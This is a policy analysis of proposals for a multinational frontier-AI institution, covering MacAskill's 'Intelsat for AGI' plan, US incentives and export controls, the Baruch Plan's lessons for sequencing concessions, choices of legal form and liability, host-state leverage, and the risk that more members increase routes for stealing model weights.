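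MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" depends on American consent, and his Forethought note gives the United States several reasons to agree. Partners would share the cost. Foreign researchers would be more willing to help if their countries had a stake in the result. Allied chip suppliers could promise the project priority and expand their factories to supply it.

The cost argument is weak at present because private companies pay for frontier training. Under MacAskill's plan, each founder invests in proportion to its equity. If a training run cost $1 trillion, which he expects by the end of the decade, the other eight founders would contribute a combined $150 billion, but the United States would have to contribute $520 billion for training that its companies now fund themselves. The trend in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* gives a far lower cost of about $38 billion in 2030.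 At that price, the eight partners would save the United States less than $6 billion, which is hardly enough to justify giving up sole control.

The talent argument is stronger, since American laboratories employ many foreigners. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from accessing the company's newest models. An administration that treats foreign staff as a security risk is unlikely to share its most valuable technology to recruit more of them.

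Pax Silica has weakened the supply-chain argument most, because Washington is getting help with its supply chain from partner countries without offering them a vote on any model. Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, four of MacAskill's eight partners, have signed the San Francisco Declaration. Helberg expected Germany and the Netherlands to follow, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

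MacAskill also lists threats that partners could make if persuasion failed. They could withhold chipmaking equipment, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or start a rival programme. He recommends that they form a coalition before approaching Washington. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects countries to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that whoever builds it first could leave them powerless. He also argues that the American demands on them would be modest, so the threats might not need to be very credible.

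MacAskill's argument therefore depends on what American leaders believe. If they expect AI to be about as important as electricity, the main reason to accept partners would be to share costs, which they have little need to do. If they expect AI to improve itself extremely quickly, they may accept partners in order to slow the race and secure their supplies. MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely in the second case but considers the first case more probable. American officials now speak of "super intelligence", but this is weak evidence that their views are changing, because some participants use the term simply to mean AI, according to a footnote to the San Francisco Declaration.

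American policy in 2026 gives no sign that the country would join a shared institution soon, so middle powers would probably have to start one without the United States.

### The Baruch Plan and the order of concessions

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, from uranium mining onwards, and would share the peaceful benefits. No state could veto penalties for violations. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the control system was working.

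The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then settle the details of control. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

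Baruch's sequence would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States kept its bombs, and Gromyko's would have made the United States destroy its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Each government was asking its rival to give up its main advantage in return for a promise. A better sequence might not have saved the plan, because the two sides also disagreed about the veto and Stalin already had a bomb programme.

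The same difficulty would arise if a treaty required states to stop training frontier models before it gave them access to a shared one. MacAskill's plan follows roughly this order. Members would accept limits on their own training when they joined, but would get access to a new model only after the institution had built it and voted to deploy it. A country with a promising national developer would have to limit that developer in exchange for a service that did not yet exist.

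Exchanging concessions for access in small steps limits what a state can lose if the other side breaks its word. Suppose a state must make concessions worth *V* in return for access of equal value. If it makes them all first, it could lose *V*. If both sides exchange in *n* equal steps, it risks only *V*/*n* at any moment, or a tenth of the total with ten steps. The institution could, for example, open a hosted model to a member once the member had secured its logins, then add more capable functions after each successful inspection.

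Hosted access suits these early steps because the institution can widen it gradually. Sharing the weights would have to come last, because nobody can hand over a working model in stages.

### What American export rules would allow

The institution's location and membership would determine whether it could buy American chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into three tiers for chip sales, but the Trump administration withdrew it later that year. That left the controls of 2022 and 2023, under which buyers in Europe, Japan and South Korea generally did not need a licence for advanced chips, while those in China and dozens of other countries did. Under those controls, a data centre in Finland could probably buy its chips without a licence, but one in Kazakhstan would need US approval. Chinese membership would also lead to much closer scrutiny,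 wherever the data centre was.

The withdrawn rule would have required a licence to transfer the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including some that foreign companies trained on American chips. American companies can now transfer weights to an ally more freely than the rule would have allowed. A future American government could restore these requirements, and a model trained in Europe on Nvidia's chips might then fall under American law.

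The US government does not need to wait for a new rule either. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block chip sales to China before it used one against Anthropic in June 2026.

It is unclear whether the law supported that order. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the weights of a hosted model never leave the United States, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export as unsettled. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may have nothing left to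 decide.

Transferring weights to a foreign institution would be an export in the ordinary sense, so the US government would have a stronger legal case for blocking it in advance than for blocking hosted access. But a company ordered to stop providing hosted access would probably comply and leave the courts to decide whether the order was lawful.

A licence granted in advance would be safer for the institution than relying on these gaps. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency powers defined by law and a path towards recognising allies' reviews. A shared institution could ask such an agency to approve a model and its safeguards before members came to depend on them. Until Congress creates the agency, the US government could send an American supplier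 a letter blocking the access it had promised, with little warning.

### A treaty organisation, a joint undertaking or a company

The founders would have to choose a legal form, which affects how fast they could start, who could join, and what happens to someone harmed by the model.

| | Treaty organisation | EU joint undertaking | Public-private company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months to years, depending on ratification | About nine months for EuroHPC, from proposal to adoption | Weeks to register, longer to agree on shares |
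| Members outside the EU | Any state, on equal terms if the treaty says so | Countries associated with EU programmes, under rules the EU can change | Any state or investor the owners accept |
| Immunity from suit | Usually broad | Limited; the EU's courts can hear claims | None |
| Liability for harm | Whatever the treaty provides | Must compensate for damage its staff cause | Ordinary law, but owners normally risk only their investment |

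A treaty can take effect quickly, as happened in two cases where a small group of states wanted to begin. CERN's convention took effect 15 months after its founders signed it, and Intelsat's interim agreements took effect on the day they opened for signature in August 1964.

The Centre for Future Generations prefers a joint undertaking, a type of EU body created under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Good Lobby, which the Centre commissioned to compare legal forms, called this one a "natural fit". The Council of the European Union can create a joint undertaking by a qualified majority, so one government cannot block it alone. EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, and Norway, Türkiye and Britain take part in it from outside the EU.

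A joint undertaking has three drawbacks for sharing a frontier model. Countries outside the EU have no vote in the Council, which can change the undertaking's rules, as it did for EuroHPC in January 2026. EuroHPC's staff are also on EU pay scales, where the highest salaries are well below the €500,000 average that the Centre wants to pay. Finally, Article 187 exists to carry out EU research and development programmes, which covers building a model but is a less obvious basis for answering tax offices' requests year after year. A joint undertaking would therefore suit a European laboratory better than a service for ministries in Canada and Japan.

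A company could move fastest and pay what it liked, and governments could keep some control over it, as they do with the uranium enrichment company Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty in 1970 that let companies enrich uranium under a joint committee of the three governments. But a company has no immunity, so the courts of its home country can order it to open its records or stop its machines, which makes it a poor place to keep other governments' confidential requests.

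Immunity protects an institution from its members, but it can also leave victims without a remedy. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where the disease killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but the American courts dismissed the case because the UN was immune. If a shared institution's model exposed patients' records, as in Australia's Medicare breach, those patients could also have no remedy.

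Immunity is also less complete than founders might expect. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, had no more immunity under a US statute than a foreign government, which can be sued over its commercial activities. An institution that sold model access in the United States might therefore be sued there unless a treaty gave it stronger immunity.

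Creditors would also need assurance that they would be paid. When the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, it owed banks and traders hundreds of millions of pounds, and the British courts decided that its member states did not have to pay. A chipmaker that knew of this case would want government guarantees before delivering billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 offers a better precedent. If an international organisation's satellite causes damage, the injured country first claims compensation from the organisation. If the organisation has not paid an agreed or determined sum within six months, the country can claim it from the member states that are parties to the convention. A treaty on a shared AI model could adopt this rule and add an independent tribunal to hear claims from individuals. The institution would then keep its immunity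 in national courts but could still be held liable.

The founders could also combine legal forms. A treaty organisation could own the weights, keep the logs and take responsibility for harm, while a company under contract trained the model and ran the machines. This would take more legal work at the start, but the treaty organisation would have the immunity its members need, and the company could set researchers' salaries flexibly.

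### The host state's power over the site

A treaty can declare the institution's buildings and records inviolable, so local police may not enter without permission, but the host country still controls the roads, electricity grid, network cables and visas. ITER, the international fusion project in southern France, has immunities under its treaty but must still follow French law on nuclear safety and licensing. A host would probably demand similar powers over a data centre that might contain dangerous models.

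In 1988 the United States used such powers as host of the United Nations when it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The General Assembly responded by moving its debate to Geneva. A multinational AI institution could not move tens of thousands of chips in the few weeks it takes to move a meeting.

CERN's site spans the French-Swiss border. Having two host countries would help a shared AI institution only if each site could work alone. Either government could stop a training run that needed both sites. If each site had its own chips and a copy of the weights, the institution could keep answering requests after losing one site. MacAskill would place half the computing capacity in the United States. If Washington seized that half, the partners would still have the other half, but they could run the latest model only if its weights were stored there.

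A small, friendly host reduces the danger of a takeover but not of outside pressure. Finland, for example, could not use a stolen frontier model to dominate its partners, but a powerful neighbour might sabotage its cables. The host agreement should therefore give the institution its own emergency power supply, a right to remove or erase the weights, and a fixed period in which to leave. A government that wanted the model badly enough would ignore the agreement, but doing so would break a treaty with every member.

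### More members and more routes for theft

Every country that joins may bring its own staff, contractors, politicians and spies. MacAskill concedes that more participants could make the weights harder to keep secret. Some critics think this alone is reason to reject a multinational project, since one theft would give the model to the states the project was meant to exclude.

Secrets have leaked from multinational nuclear projects before. The German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs joined the American atomic bomb project as part of the British team and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked in Amsterdam for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, where he translated German centrifuge designs. He could see them there only because Germany was sharing them with its partners. He took what he had learned to Pakistan, which used it in its nuclear weapons programme.

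But Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, were Americans, so excluding foreigners would not have kept the secret. The risk of a leak depends on how many people can reach the weights and how carefully the institution vets them. Suppose each such person has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. With 500 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 per cent. If nine members each added 50 people of their own, it would rise to about 9 per cent. If they instead nominated candidates for the existing 500 posts, and the vetting were equally strict, it would stay at about 5 per cent. The institution can therefore give a country a vote without giving its officials access to the weights.

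A multinational institution might also be more secure than the companies that hold these models now. MacAskill expects government involvement to make such a project more secure than private development, but not more secure than a project run by the United States alone. The partners could require strict security from their contractors and withhold training methods from most members, since a member that only wants to use a model doesn't need to know how to build it. Intelsat, by contrast, shared its technical information among its members.

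Membership can also reduce a country's motive for theft, but the effect varies by country. Admitting Iceland would add few risks and remove almost none. Admitting China might remove one of the strongest motives for theft, but it would also give a capable intelligence service legitimate reasons to visit. The institution could sensibly offer such a country hosted access without staff posts.

Some supporters of joint development argue that a limited spread of the technology would be good because it would stop one country from using a monopoly to dominate the others. This is a reasonable argument for giving copies to several trusted partners, but it does not apply to theft, because nobody can choose who receives further copies of a stolen model.
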